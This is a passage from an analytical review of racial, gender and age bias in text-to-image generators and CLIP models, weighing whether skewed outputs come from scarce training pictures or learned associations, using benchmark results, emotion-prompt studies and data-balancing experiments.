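A more basic problem is that the published factors may have been calculated with the wrong signs. According to the text of the 2024 version, deviations in the same direction lower the factor, but the printed formula adds them and subtracts deviations in opposite directions. The 2026 version prints a formula that matches the text. The factors for all eight models are identical in the two versions, so either the program used the intended signs from the start, or the results were not recalculated when the formula was corrected. If the program followed the formula printed in 2024, a factor of 0.64 means that the models lean towards ignorance.

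The factors for race give some reason to suspect this. *BIGbench* reports its score only as an average over sex, race and age, but *FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, reports the three separately. It tested seven of the eight models with 2,654 prompts and printed the same reversed signs.

| Attribute | Range of factors across seven models |
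|---|---:|
| Gender | 0.546–0.665 |
| Race | 0.622–0.721 |
| Age | 0.543–0.564 |

Race has the highest factors, which should indicate the most discrimination, but the printed formula may have raised them. With the world population as the reference, the formula would count White people's deviations as opposite only if their share of the pictures for an unfavourable word fell below roughly a tenth or a seventh. Such low shares are probably uncommon, since *Newer Is Not Fairer* found an average White share of 56.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 60.7% for SDXL across its occupation prompts. If so, White people would be above the reference for most pairs, and the intended rule should push the race factor well below 0.5, whereas adding those deviations, as the printed formula does, would push it up.

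This isn't proof, because FAIntbench used both US and United Nations statistics, and if its race shares came from the US, deviations in opposite directions would be more common. Adjectives such as "poor" may also push the White share far below the average for occupations. Luo and colleagues have published their code, which would settle the matter, but until someone checks it, the factors are weak evidence for either explanation.

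The results for debiasing methods do not help to decide whether the skew comes from too few pictures of a group or from stereotypes in the data. Luo and colleagues applied three such methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. FairDiffusion and PreciseDebias add words for different groups to the prompt in set proportions, and Finetune Fair Diffusion retrains the model.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Default score (%) | Factor |
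|---|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 86.64 | 0.640 |
| With FairDiffusion | 89.18 | 0.583 |
| With PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 0.576 |
| With Finetune Fair Diffusion | 92.29 | 0.559 |

Luo and colleagues interpret the lower factors as a reduction in discrimination. But any method that brings the generated shares closer to the reference makes the deviations smaller, which leaves the factor closer to its starting point of 0.5. This happens whichever kind of bias the model had and whichever signs the program used. A factor of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a model with no bias would get it, and so would a model with equal amounts of both kinds.

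### What PixArt's smaller training set shows

PixArt-Σ has the lowest default score in the table, but its factor is in the same range as the other models'. Luo and colleagues note that it was trained on a much smaller dataset. They infer that a small dataset worsens the defaults, while discrimination depends on distributional quality, meaning how faithfully the data pair groups with contexts and captions.

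A smaller collection, however, does not necessarily have a smaller share of any group. If we kept a random tenth of the invented collection from the first section, group B would have about 200 pictures instead of 2,000, but its share and associations would stay about the same. A model trained on that tenth should therefore have roughly the same defaults, whether a low share or a stereotype causes them. To test whether a low share causes the bias, researchers would need to compare models trained on data with different shares of the group, as Maluleke and colleagues did with faces.

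PixArt had the best named-group score of the eight models, at 95.67%, although even PixArt did much worse on prompts for couples. If its training set had held too few pictures of some groups to learn from, the model should often have failed when a prompt asked for them. The high score therefore suggests that it had enough pictures of each group, at least for the broad categories that the benchmark checks.

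In *FAIntbench*, however, PixArt had the worst named-group score of the seven models, at 69.9%, compared with 76.2% for SDXL. The later result is probably more reliable, because *FAIntbench* labelled the pictures with an adjusted version of CLIP that got race right only 76% of the time in its validation test. But the later tables are inconsistent. They give PixArt a default score of 80.49% for adjectives overall, which is lower than its scores for both favourable adjectives (84.85%) and unfavourable ones (83.96%), and that is impossible for an average. If the overall score were about 84%, PixArt would probably still rank last, but by a smaller margin.

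Captions, rather than size, could explain a poor default score alongside a good named-group score. Detailed captions that state who is in the picture should help a model follow a prompt such as "a Black farmer", but they give it little guidance for a prompt such as "a farmer". The comparison between PixArt and the other models does not hold captions, text encoder or network design constant, so any of these could explain the differences between their scores.

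### One template and six emotions

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* offers a cleaner test, because its prompts differ by a single word. The researchers asked eight models from 2023 to 2025 for "a photorealistic portrait" of a person facing the camera. Each prompt either included "happy", "sad", "angry", "surprised", "disgusted" or "fearful", or named no emotion. Each model made 1,000 faces for each version, or 56,000 in total. An automatic classifier then labelled the faces by gender and race. On a set of real photographs, it was 97% accurate for gender and 90% for race. These are the percentages for all eight models combined.

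| Emotion in prompt | White | Black | Asian | Other | Men | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.0 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 8.1 |
| Happy | 42.7 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 20.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 |
| Sad | 72.7 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 14.1 | 73.9 | 20.9 |
| Fearful | 81.8 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 73.3 | 23.5 |
| Surprised | 83.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 79.5 | 0.4 |
| Disgusted | 81.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 90.8 | 43.3 |
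| Angry | 63.1 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 59.4 |

The Black share is fourteen times as high for "happy" as for "disgusted", and women make up 42% of the faces when the prompt names no emotion but under 5% for "angry". If each group had a fixed deficit, the columns would be nearly constant. Each row has 8,000 faces, so chance can't explain the differences. Most of the shifts also appeared within individual models, where 180 of 192 comparisons passed a strict test of statistical significance.

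The clearest example is Hunyuan, the Chinese model that drew about 90% Asian faces when the prompt named no emotion. For "angry", only 2.5% of the faces from all eight models combined were Asian. Even if Hunyuan drew all of those faces, its own Asian share would be below 20%, so adding one adjective removed most of the Asian faces from its output.

These results contradict both the fixed deficit that scarcity predicts and the pattern that Luo and colleagues describe. White people became more common with all four unpleasant emotions and less common with "happy". The highest White share came with "surprised", which is neither clearly favourable nor unfavourable, and nearly everyone in those pictures was between 20 and 39. A test that only compares favourable words with unfavourable ones would miss the effect of "surprised".

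The rule in BiasIG can produce misleading labels, as it does for "happy" and "sad". The emotion study puts White people at around 11% of the world population. Their shares for the two prompts, 42.7% and 72.7%, are both far above that, so the 30-point difference counts as ignorance. Black people, at about 17% of the world population, are slightly above their reference for "happy" and well below it for "sad", which counts as discrimination. But the deviation for White people is more than twenty times as large and would dominate the result.

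Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also shift the output, as Seshadri and colleagues found for attorneys, so a test of meaning needs a check on wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tried five wordings for each occupation and found that men's share typically varied by 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. But it used only 20 pictures per wording, and chance alone would produce variation of about 11 points if half the people were men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* ran a better check by replacing "sad" with "unhappy". The two words gave almost the same mix of gender and race in all eight models, although "unhappy" produced older people in some of them.

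Women made up 46.2% of the people Kolors drew when researchers asked for a person in English, but only 0.3% when they asked in Chinese. Neither prompt mentioned gender. Kolors was trained on the same pictures in both cases, so a shortage of pictures of women can't explain the Chinese result. The Chinese captions may have used "person" mostly for men, or the part of the model that processes Chinese text may have placed "person" closer to "man". The other three Chinese models showed no such change.

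Scarcity could still plausibly explain part of the default. With no emotion in the prompt, four of the eight models drew fewer than 1% Black faces and no young Black women. The low overall shares explain those absences well enough. Two other models drew fewer young Black women than their separate shares of young people, women and Black people would imply. If these attributes were independent, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have drawn about 23 young Black women in 1,000 pictures, but it drew six. Wan2.1 would have drawn about 93 but drew 64. Flux and Qwen also fell short, but by amounts that could easily be chance. A shortfall beyond what the overall shares imply requires some link between the attributes.

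### Where the associations come from

The shifts for emotion words only partly match the stereotypes that people report. In surveys, people tend to associate anger with men and sadness and fear with women, but the models drew more men for all three. The researchers suggest that the models learned a coarser association from their training pictures, and they cite an audit of LAION-5B that found links between emotion words in captions and people's gender and race. They did not check whether those links run in the same direction as the shifts they measured. Outsiders don't know enough about the Chinese models' training data to check this for those models.

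Fraser and colleagues also started from surveys. They took 16 pairs of traits from a theory in social psychology, predicted which groups each trait would produce, and compared the predictions with portraits from three systems. Some of the predictions were correct. Midjourney drew more men for words about power and status, such as "dominating", and more women for words such as "powerless". Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew lighter-skinned people for "modern" and "science-oriented" than for "traditional" and "religious".

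But the researchers had also expected darker skin for words that suggest a lack of warmth or honesty, since survey respondents rate Black people lower on those qualities. Instead, DALL-E 2 drew lighter-skinned people for "untrustworthy", "threatening" and "unpleasant", and Stable Diffusion did so for "dishonest" and "threatening". These results rest on dozens of pictures for each group of words, so they are somewhat firmer than the result for "poor" alone. DALL-E 2's results may also reflect OpenAI's efforts to diversify the people the model drew.

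*Draw an Ugly Person* (2025) found a similar pattern. In one set of prompts, every picture for "cruel", "intolerant" and "selfish" showed a White person. The samples were small, with about 16 pictures per adjective, and White people were common throughout the output. Even so, together with the emotion results, this makes it doubtful that generators generally associate White people with favourable words. The associations with poverty and crime seem to be specific, and a model can have them while still drawing White people for "dishonest" or "disgusted".

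The evidence is more consistent for gender. Porikli and Porikli found that men made up 47% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of favourable actions and 87% in its pictures of unfavourable actions. In Flux-1, the figures were 51% and 68%. Too few pictures of women in the training data would have made women rare in both sets, but they were not rare in either model's pictures of favourable actions.

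Newer commercial models also respond to the situation in the prompt. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, GPT Image 1.5 and FLUX.2 Pro, with prompts about emergencies that did not say who was involved. Existing skews were larger in the emergencies than in more general scenes, most of all for gender, followed by age and skin tone. Most of the people shown in danger were men, and so were most of the nearest bystanders. The models therefore seem to have associated men with the emergency itself, not just with rescuing women.

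### Whether omissions in captions could produce the shifts

A skew that changes with the prompt could come from captions as well as pictures. For instance, people might name the race of someone who looks disgusted only when that person isn't White. The size of the shifts gives some idea of how likely this is.

In the combined results from *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the odds of a Black face against a White one are about 1 to 2 for "happy" and 1 to 60 for "disgusted", a 27-fold difference. If the pictures associated both emotions equally with each group, and captions for White people followed the same habits for both words, then to explain this difference, captions would have to name the race of at least 96% of the Black people described as disgusted, even if they never named it for the happy ones. In van Miltenburg's counts, only 4.4% of the descriptions of Black babies had a racial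 label. Web captions may name race more often than that, but they are unlikely to name it for nearly all Black people who look disgusted and for none who look happy.

Captions reveal gender far more often, so omission could matter more for gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions for pictures of mechanics revealed the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. That gap would roughly double the odds of a man when the prompt leaves gender out. Adding the word "angry" to a prompt without an emotion made the odds of a man fifteen times as high, so most of that shift must come from who appears in pictures of angry people, or from the model exaggerating a smaller difference.

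## What happens when the prompt names the group

Stable Diffusion rarely draws an Indian person unless the prompt asks for one. In the pictures of workers that *Newer Is Not Fairer* collected from four versions of the model, only 0.7% of the people looked Indian. Yet one of those versions, SDXL, usually obeys a prompt that names a group. Luo and colleagues report that it drew the requested sex, race or age in 96.4% of its pictures for occupations. Suppose every failure came from prompts for South Asian people. If the benchmark's nine group labels count equally, SDXL would still have got those prompts right about two-thirds of the time. (For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 92.6%, the same calculation guarantees only a third.)

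SDXL must therefore have seen enough pictures to learn roughly what South Asian people look like. It could still leave them out when a prompt doesn't name them, because they make up a small share of the training pictures, because of stereotypes, or because of omissions in the captions.

### Prompts that only hint at a group

A surname or place in a prompt can suggest a group without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found the largest racial disparities for surnames and places where Black people make up more than 40% of the population. Its examples for Imagen 4 Fast include "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Charles".

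A low overall share would produce the same pattern as a failure to use these hints, even if the model had learned what every one of them implied. Suppose its odds of drawing a Black person are always a quarter of the correct odds. Where Black people are 5% of the population, it draws them 1.3% of the time, a gap of less than four percentage points. Where they are 60%, it draws them 27% of the time, a gap of 33 points. Large gaps for places like Baltimore therefore fit the scarcity hypothesis, but they would also appear if the model had learned little about who lives there.

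### Why a request can fail

Pictures captioned "a female mechanic" nearly always show a woman. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore draw a woman for that prompt, however rare women mechanics were in the data. If a model draws a man instead, it must have learned the combination of "female" and "mechanic" badly. The low proportion of women among mechanics in the data doesn't directly cause this failure, though it can directly cause bias when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

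An image generator that draws a man when asked for a "female mechanic" may have seen too few pictures of women mechanics. Or it may link "mechanic" with men so strongly that the word "female" doesn't outweigh the link. These causes are hard to separate because a stereotype also tends to reduce the number of pictures of people who defy it. To tell them apart, we need combinations that are rare in pictures but don't defy a stereotype, or the reverse.

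| Combination | Example | If too few pictures are the cause | If a strong association is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, with no stereotype | A Latino man tuning a harp | Failure | Success |
| Common, but against a stereotype | A female mechanic | Success | Failure |

A model that fails at both probably has trouble with combinations in general, whatever they are.

When a prompt names a gender that goes against a stereotype, image generators mostly draw it correctly if the combination is common. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the gender that the caption revealed. This test favoured the model, which had been trained on those captions, but it shows that a strong default towards one gender need not override the prompt.

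How often a generator draws the requested group varies with the occupation. Luo and colleagues found that SDXL did so in 99.4% of pictures for business jobs, 87.2% for protective services such as policing and firefighting, and 79.8% for a category made up of day labourers, ragpickers and "urban wanderers". The requested groups were the same each time, so their overall scarcity in the training data can't explain the difference. Associations between groups and jobs might, but "ragpicker" is also a rare word in captions, and the program that labelled the pictures may have misclassified people with helmets or weathered faces.

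All eight models also followed prompts with unfavourable adjectives slightly less well than prompts with favourable ones, by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Such a small gap could come from stereotypes, but also from the difficulty of drawing a "deceitful" person at all.

Prompts about disabled people, such as "a judge who uses a wheelchair" or "a teacher who uses a wheelchair", would suit this kind of comparison. Luo and colleagues left disability out of their benchmark because they lacked statistics on it. That makes sense for the default score, which needs a reference population, but a named-group score only requires checking whether the picture matches the prompt.

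### A newer model's response to strong defaults

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested whether strong defaults make a model harder to steer. For each test case, it generated three pictures with Alibaba's Qwen-Image using a neutral prompt. It then asked explicitly for either the stereotypical attribute or its opposite. Overall, requests for the stereotypical attribute succeeded 72.0% of the time, and requests for its opposite succeeded 48.1% of the time.

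| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 80.9% | about 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | about 53% |

The gap grows as the default gets stronger, but only because stereotypical requests succeed more often. Requests against the default did not succeed less often as it got stronger, as they should have if a strong default overrode the prompt. The pattern was the same when a second AI model, GPT-5.4, labelled the pictures.

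The stereotype may still have an effect even though the right-hand column is flat. In rows where none of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype, most failed requests for the opposite produced neither attribute, which suggests that those attributes were hard to draw or hard to see. The attributes in the other rows may be easier to draw or see, but a stronger effect of the stereotype may cancel that advantage. Either way, this model failed to follow nearly half the requests that went against a default.

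### An East Asian husband and a White wife

Models that can draw a member of a group alone often fail when the prompt asks for two people. These are the ranges across the eight models Luo and colleagues tested.

| People in the prompt | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person with an occupation | 90.6 | 98.1 |
| One person with a trait, such as "honest" | 88.9 | 97.9 |
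| A teacher and student, or a similar pair | 80.1 | 92.8 |
| A manager and intern, or a similar pair | 76.8 | 92.4 |
| A husband and wife, or two friends | 54.0 | 73.1 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few varied pictures of several people. But teachers and students also come in pairs, and the models handled them much better than couples and friends. This may be because spouses and friends tend to resemble each other. About nine in ten married people in the United States had a spouse of the same race or ethnicity in 2015. A model that has learned this pattern may make the two people in a couple look alike, even when the prompt describes them differently.

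In the most informative example, all the models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife", but mostly managed a White husband with an East Asian wife. Both couples have one person of each race, so neither the overall scarcity of East Asian people in the training data nor the difficulty of drawing a mixed couple can explain the difference.

Luo and colleagues believe the two pairings are about equally common in real life, so they conclude that the models discriminate. But the Pew Research Center report they cite contradicts that belief. In the report, *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia*, Livingston and Brown (2017) used US census survey data and found that 11% of newlywed couples of mixed race or ethnicity were a White man and an Asian woman, while only 4% were a White woman and an Asian man. They also found that 36% of newlywed Asian women had married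 someone of another race or ethnicity, compared with 21% of newlywed Asian men.

These figures don't establish how often each pairing appears in the training data, because Pew's "Asian" category includes South and Southeast Asian people and Pacific Islanders as well as East Asian people, and the models learned from pictures taken in many countries. But the argument that relies on the pairings being equally common fails, so scarcity is again a possible explanation.

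A threefold difference in the number of pictures may not be enough to turn frequent success into failure. It is less than half of a tenfold step on the logarithmic curve that Udandarao and colleagues found for other concepts, so it should make one pairing only somewhat harder to draw. The difference could matter more if a model needs a minimum number of pictures to learn a pairing, like the threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated for individual people and art styles. A model with 200 pictures of one pairing and 600 of the other might then learn only the second. Counts that low are conceivable even in a huge collection, because captions seldom name the race of both spouses.

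The stereotype explanation is also plausible. In the 2024 version of their work, Luo and colleagues point to a widespread belief that East Asian men have difficulty finding spouses who aren't Asian. Asking the models for an East Asian man and a White woman who are coworkers would help separate the explanations. If the models could draw the coworkers but not the couple, the problem would lie in what they had learned about couples. Researchers would still have to count such couples in the training pictures to find out whether they were too rare to learn from.

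### South Asian tennis players

Naming one attribute in a prompt can change another that the prompt doesn't specify. Luo and colleagues used SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, to generate images of tennis players and counted the women.

| Prompt | Women (%) |
|---|---:|
| Tennis player | 50.9 |
| White tennis player | 56.3 |
| Black tennis player | 40.0 |
| East Asian tennis player | 35.3 |
| South Asian tennis player | 21.9 |

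Adding "South Asian" to the prompt divides the odds that the image shows a woman by 3.7. Luo and colleagues describe the other four results as more balanced, although adding "East Asian" also reduces the number of women by nearly a third. They blame gaps in the data, such as a lack of pictures of South Asian women athletes.

"Lack" could mean two things here. If the data have few pictures of South Asian tennis players of either gender, the model has few examples to learn from, but that doesn't explain why it generates mostly men. If most of the South Asian tennis players in the data are men, the model may have learned the proportion correctly, and adding pictures with the same mix would leave women at about 22%. The result therefore looks more like the effect of an association than of a shortage of examples.

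A shortage of pictures may still contribute by making the model rely on associations it learned for each word separately. Girrbach and colleagues found South Asian men strongly linked with cricket and kabaddi, so a model trained on few pictures of South Asian tennis players might combine "South Asian" with "player" and generate a man. Prompting for "a South Asian person" would show whether men dominate even without tennis, and prompting for "a South Asian woman playing tennis" would show whether the model can draw her at all.

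This side effect matters for methods that diversify pictures by adding race words to prompts. If a program added the four labels in the table equally often, the pictures would become more varied by race, but women's share of the tennis players would fall from 50.9% to 38.4%.

More recent models have similar side effects. For example, Choi and colleagues found that laptops and cars in the generated images changed when the prompt named a group.

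### Black doctors and White children

Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens (*Reflections before the storm*, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2023) tried to get Midjourney 5.1 to reverse a familiar image from charity campaigns, in which a White doctor helps Black children. The model could draw Black African doctors or suffering White children when asked for either alone, but it failed when asked for both together.

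Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that in over 350 pictures, the children were almost always Black, and by Alenichev's estimate 22 of the doctors were White. Naming a task, such as giving vaccines or food, didn't help. Requests for traditional African healers helping White children produced 152 pictures, 25 of which showed White men in beads and bold prints. One did show a Black healer with a White child, but the child also wore beaded necklaces.

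Each half of the prompt worked alone, so the training data had enough pictures of both groups. With the full prompt, the model drew Black children far more often than White doctors. If it had only confused which race belonged to whom, a common problem when a prompt describes two people, it should have made both errors about equally often. The imbalance suggests that "suffering children" and "African" together influenced the children's race more strongly than "white" did. The experiment can't show how much of that influence came from a stereotype about patients and how much from the word "African", which also suggests where the scene takes place.

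Pictures of Black doctors with White patients may also be rare in the training data. Michigan Public describes an earlier study that looked at roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations and criticised pictures of vulnerable-looking Black children and of African people out of context. Photographs like these could both teach a model the stereotype and leave it few examples of the reverse. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test a rare pairing with no history of stereotyped pictures, such as a Black violin teacher with a White pupil.

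Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua had a similar problem when he asked Midjourney for elegant African men on a fashion runway and got people in ragged clothes. He then gave it about 40 pictures to imitate, some of them edited, and it produced the stylish older Africans he wanted. The model could evidently draw such people when given examples, so the problem was what it had learned to associate with the words.

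*Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) reports on a February 2026 panel at which Alenichev described experiments with Midjourney. A complex prompt eventually produced Black doctors with White children. As he made further versions of the picture, however, the doctor turned White and the children turned Black. This favours the association explanation, since the model was evidently able to draw the scene he had asked for. But Sadki's account gives neither counts nor the version of Midjourney, so it doesn't show how newer versions compare with the one from 2023.

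### Chest X-rays of groups missing from the training data

A web collection can have many pictures of a group but very few that match a prompt with several other attributes. Suppose 2% of a billion pictures show South Asian people, 45% of those people are women, and one picture in ten thousand shows tennis. If these attributes are independent, the collection has 900 pictures of South Asian women playing tennis. If 5% of those women are over 60, only 45 pictures show an older South Asian woman playing tennis.

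Medical collections reach such low counts with far fewer attributes. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, trained image generators on chest X-rays from a hospital collection. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training pictures each, from 26 to 48 patients. X-rays isolate the effect of scarcity better than web photographs because they show no job, clothes or surroundings, but they don't isolate it completely, since some diseases are more common in some groups.

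Ibrahim and colleagues compared three generators. RoentGen-v2 receives the patient's age, sex and race in the written prompt. FairDiffusion does too, but adjusts its training to give some groups more weight. This is a different method from the FairDiffusion tested on BiasIG. CompDiff converts age, sex and race into separate sets of numbers and then combines them, so it can learn about each age or race from all patients of that age or race.

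The researchers then deliberately removed some groups from the training data. They made two versions, one without the eight rarest combinations and one without the next eight. They trained each generator three times on each version, which gave 18 models, and asked for X-rays of the missing groups. They compared the generated X-rays with real ones from the same groups, using a form of FID based on a network trained on medical images.

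CompDiff had the lowest average distance (FID) from the real X-rays for all 16 missing combinations. Its average advantage was 2.36 points over RoentGen-v2 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.71) and 1.25 points over FairDiffusion, though the second interval just included zero. Small samples can distort FID, so the researchers repeated the comparisons with a correction and with a second measure, and mostly got the same ranking.

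Two radiologists also rated X-rays of the missing groups without knowing which generator had made them.

| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match to the requested clinical finding (−2 to +2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |

Two of the three generators made fairly realistic pictures of older Asian women, even though their training data contained none. They could learn about older patients, women and Asian patients separately, and then combine what they had learned. RoentGen-v2 had the same gap in its data but scored much lower for realism, so how well this worked depended on the method.

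The radiologists judged anatomy and disease, not whether the X-rays matched the requested group, such as Asian men over 80. In a separate test of models trained on all the groups, an automatic classifier recognised the requested race in 94.9% of CompDiff's X-rays, compared with 97% to 98% for the other two methods, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment that removed groups compared the methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much quality each one lost as a result.

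Photographs of people are harder to assemble from parts, because the model has to place two bodies in a scene and give each the right features. But the parts of the failed requests were common. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering White children, and the models in BiasIG could draw an East Asian person and a White person as a couple. If generators can combine ages, sexes and races they have never seen together, a shortage of training pictures showing the combination doesn't by itself explain why these requests failed. The model must also be bad at combining the parts, or have learned a stereotype that works against the combination.

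## Whether more data or better-balanced data removes the bias

A developer whose generator draws too few women as bosses can change the training data in several ways. Collecting more pictures from the same websites would keep the same mix of pictures. Adding pictures of women in general would raise women's overall share. Choosing pictures so that bosses are as common among women as among men would remove the association between bosses and men.

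The invented collection from the first section shows how much these remedies differ. It had 8,000 pictures of group A and 2,000 of group B. Bosses were half as common in B's pictures as in A's, and cleaners were three times as common. The table does not account for differences in captions.

| Collection | B's share of people | B's share of bosses | B's share of cleaners | Number of B bosses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
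| Original | 20.0% | 11.1% | 42.9% | 100 |
| Ten times as many pictures of everyone | 20.0% | 11.1% | 42.9% | 1,000 |
| Four times as many pictures of B | 50.0% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 400 |
| Original shares, no associations | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 200 |
| Equal shares, no associations | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 800 |

Using ten times as much data changes none of the percentages in the table. Making the groups' overall shares equal still leaves B with a third of the bosses and three quarters of the cleaners. Removing the associations between groups and words gives B the same share for every word, but that share stays at 20% unless the developer also adds pictures of B.

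Every remedy also raises the number of B bosses in the training data. If a developer broke the associations and the generator then drew more B bosses, a supporter of the scarcity hypothesis could credit the extra pictures. The most useful experiments avoid this problem by removing common kinds of pictures instead of adding rare ones.

### Pianos and submarines

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, such as a piano and a submarine. They took a generator that had not yet learned either concept, trained it on pictures of one or the other, then used 25 captions to ask for both in the same picture. An AI model checked whether each result showed both concepts in the right relation to each other.

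| Pair | Pictures of the commoner concept | Pictures of the rarer concept | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Five times as much data made almost no difference. Out of 25 captions per pair, the first pair had one more success and the second had two fewer. Discarding 99% of the pictures of the more common concept in the first pair, and 90% in the second, raised the total from 10 successes in 50 to 30 in 50. The number of pictures of the rarer concept stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from a greater variety of examples.

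However, the improvement after balancing could have come from more training on the rarer concept. Every version of the generator got 20,000 training steps. With 15,000 pictures of one concept and 150 of the other, about one training example in a hundred showed the rarer one, compared with one in two after balancing. The balanced version therefore trained on the same 150 pictures about fifty times as often. Longer training on the unbalanced pictures might have closed some of the gap, although developers usually have a fixed training budget.

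The researchers tested only two pairs of concepts. All were objects except the twins, and the test ignored the twins' gender and race. The two concepts in a pair never appeared together in any version, so balancing changed each concept's share without adding any pictures of the two together. The result supports the scarcity hypothesis if scarcity means a low share of the pictures, but counts against it if scarcity means a low number of them.

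The experiment's prompts named both concepts, so the closest equivalent for people is a request such as "one East Asian husband with one White wife". The experiment suggests that more wedding photographs with the usual mix of couples would do little to help a generator fulfil that request. It is weaker evidence about whom a generator draws for "a boss", because a piano and a submarine can both appear in one picture, but a single boss has to look like a member of one group or another.

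Deleting most of a collection is wasteful, so the researchers also developed a way to rebalance the training itself. A diffusion model can estimate the noise in a picture with or without the caption. Without it, the estimate leans towards whatever is common in the data, so the error tends to be larger when the picture shows something rare. The method uses this error as a weight:

loss = ‖ε − ε₀‖^0.8 × ‖ε − ε_c‖²

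ε is the actual noise, ε₀ is the estimate without the caption, and ε_c is the estimate with it. The weighting therefore gives rare things more influence on the network. In a generator trained from scratch on 31 million pictures, it raised success on a set of difficult combinations from 46% to 63%. Using it only for the last of four passes through the data raised success to just 52%.

### When an uneven mix does little harm

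Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, varied the size and imbalance of the training set separately and found that imbalance mattered less than size. They trained small generators on between 2,000 and 100,000 computer-made scenes of spheres and cubes. Every colour, position or number of objects was equally common in some sets, while in others the frequencies were very uneven, in a pattern modelled on web captions.

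In simple scenes, the generators drew the right colours and positions more than 90% of the time, even when trained on small and heavily skewed sets. Counting accuracy was poor with 10,000 or 50,000 scenes and recovered with 100,000, largely regardless of the skew. With small sets, adding objects to the scenes also reduced accuracy for colours and positions. Jeong and colleagues conclude that crowded scenes are a bigger problem than imbalance.

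Their work also shows that a correlation between rarity and failure doesn't prove that rarity causes the failure. Stable Diffusion 3 draws the right number of objects more often when that number is common in captions. Scarcity may not be the reason, because large numbers are both rare in captions and hard to draw, as the objects crowd the picture. Something similar could happen with people if a group appears mostly in small or crowded photographs.

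Leaving combinations out of the training data harmed the generators more than including them at uneven frequencies. The researchers paired ten colours with ten values of another attribute, making 100 combinations, and left out up to 80 of them. The more they left out, the worse the generators became at drawing the missing ones. Larger training sets helped but did not prevent the decline. When the missing combinations were pairs of everyday objects, the generators often drew only one of the two.

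These results are compatible with those for the piano and the submarine. *Imbalance in Balance* tested an uneven mix together with a combination missing from the training data, whereas Jeong and colleagues tested the two separately. Generators may handle an uneven mix well when they only have to reproduce what was in their training data, but do poorly when they also have to combine it in a new way. Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' X-ray generators handled missing groups well, but only eight combinations were missing at a time.

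If this applies to people, photographs of each group in many jobs and settings would help more than a larger number of photographs in only a few. The evidence is indirect, though, because the scenes contained no people and the main experiments used numerical codes instead of captions.

### From 400 million pictures to two billion

Researchers have trained the same model designs on two public collections of captioned pictures, LAION-400M and LAION-2B, which is five times as large. Comparing these models on pictures of people can test the effect of dataset size. The models are versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, so they can show what a model associates with a group but not whom a generator would draw.

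In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested such models on portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. Each model chose the best of eight labels for each portrait: "human being", "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person" and four animal labels. The table gives the percentage of men that each of three designs labelled "criminal".

| Model | Training pairs | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
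|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 400 million | 89 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 2 billion | 49 | 38 | 27 | 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 400 million | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 2 billion | 80 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 400 million | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 2 billion | 77 | 71 | 61 | 29 |

The larger collection made the larger model apply the label far more often, but made both smaller models apply it less often. Birhane and colleagues emphasise the larger model, in which the rate for Black men rose from 12% to 77%. But most of that rise came from the model switching from one insulting label to another. For Black men, its average probability for "criminal" rose by 63 points, while its probability for "suspicious person" fell by 65 and that for "human being" barely changed.

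The rate also rose steeply for White men. With the smaller collection, the odds that the larger model would label a Black man "criminal" were 1.6 times those for a White man, and this ratio rose to 2.2 with the larger collection. The ratio fell in both smaller models. More data therefore had no consistent effect on the racial gap, and it did not remove the gap, since Black men received the label most often in all six rows.

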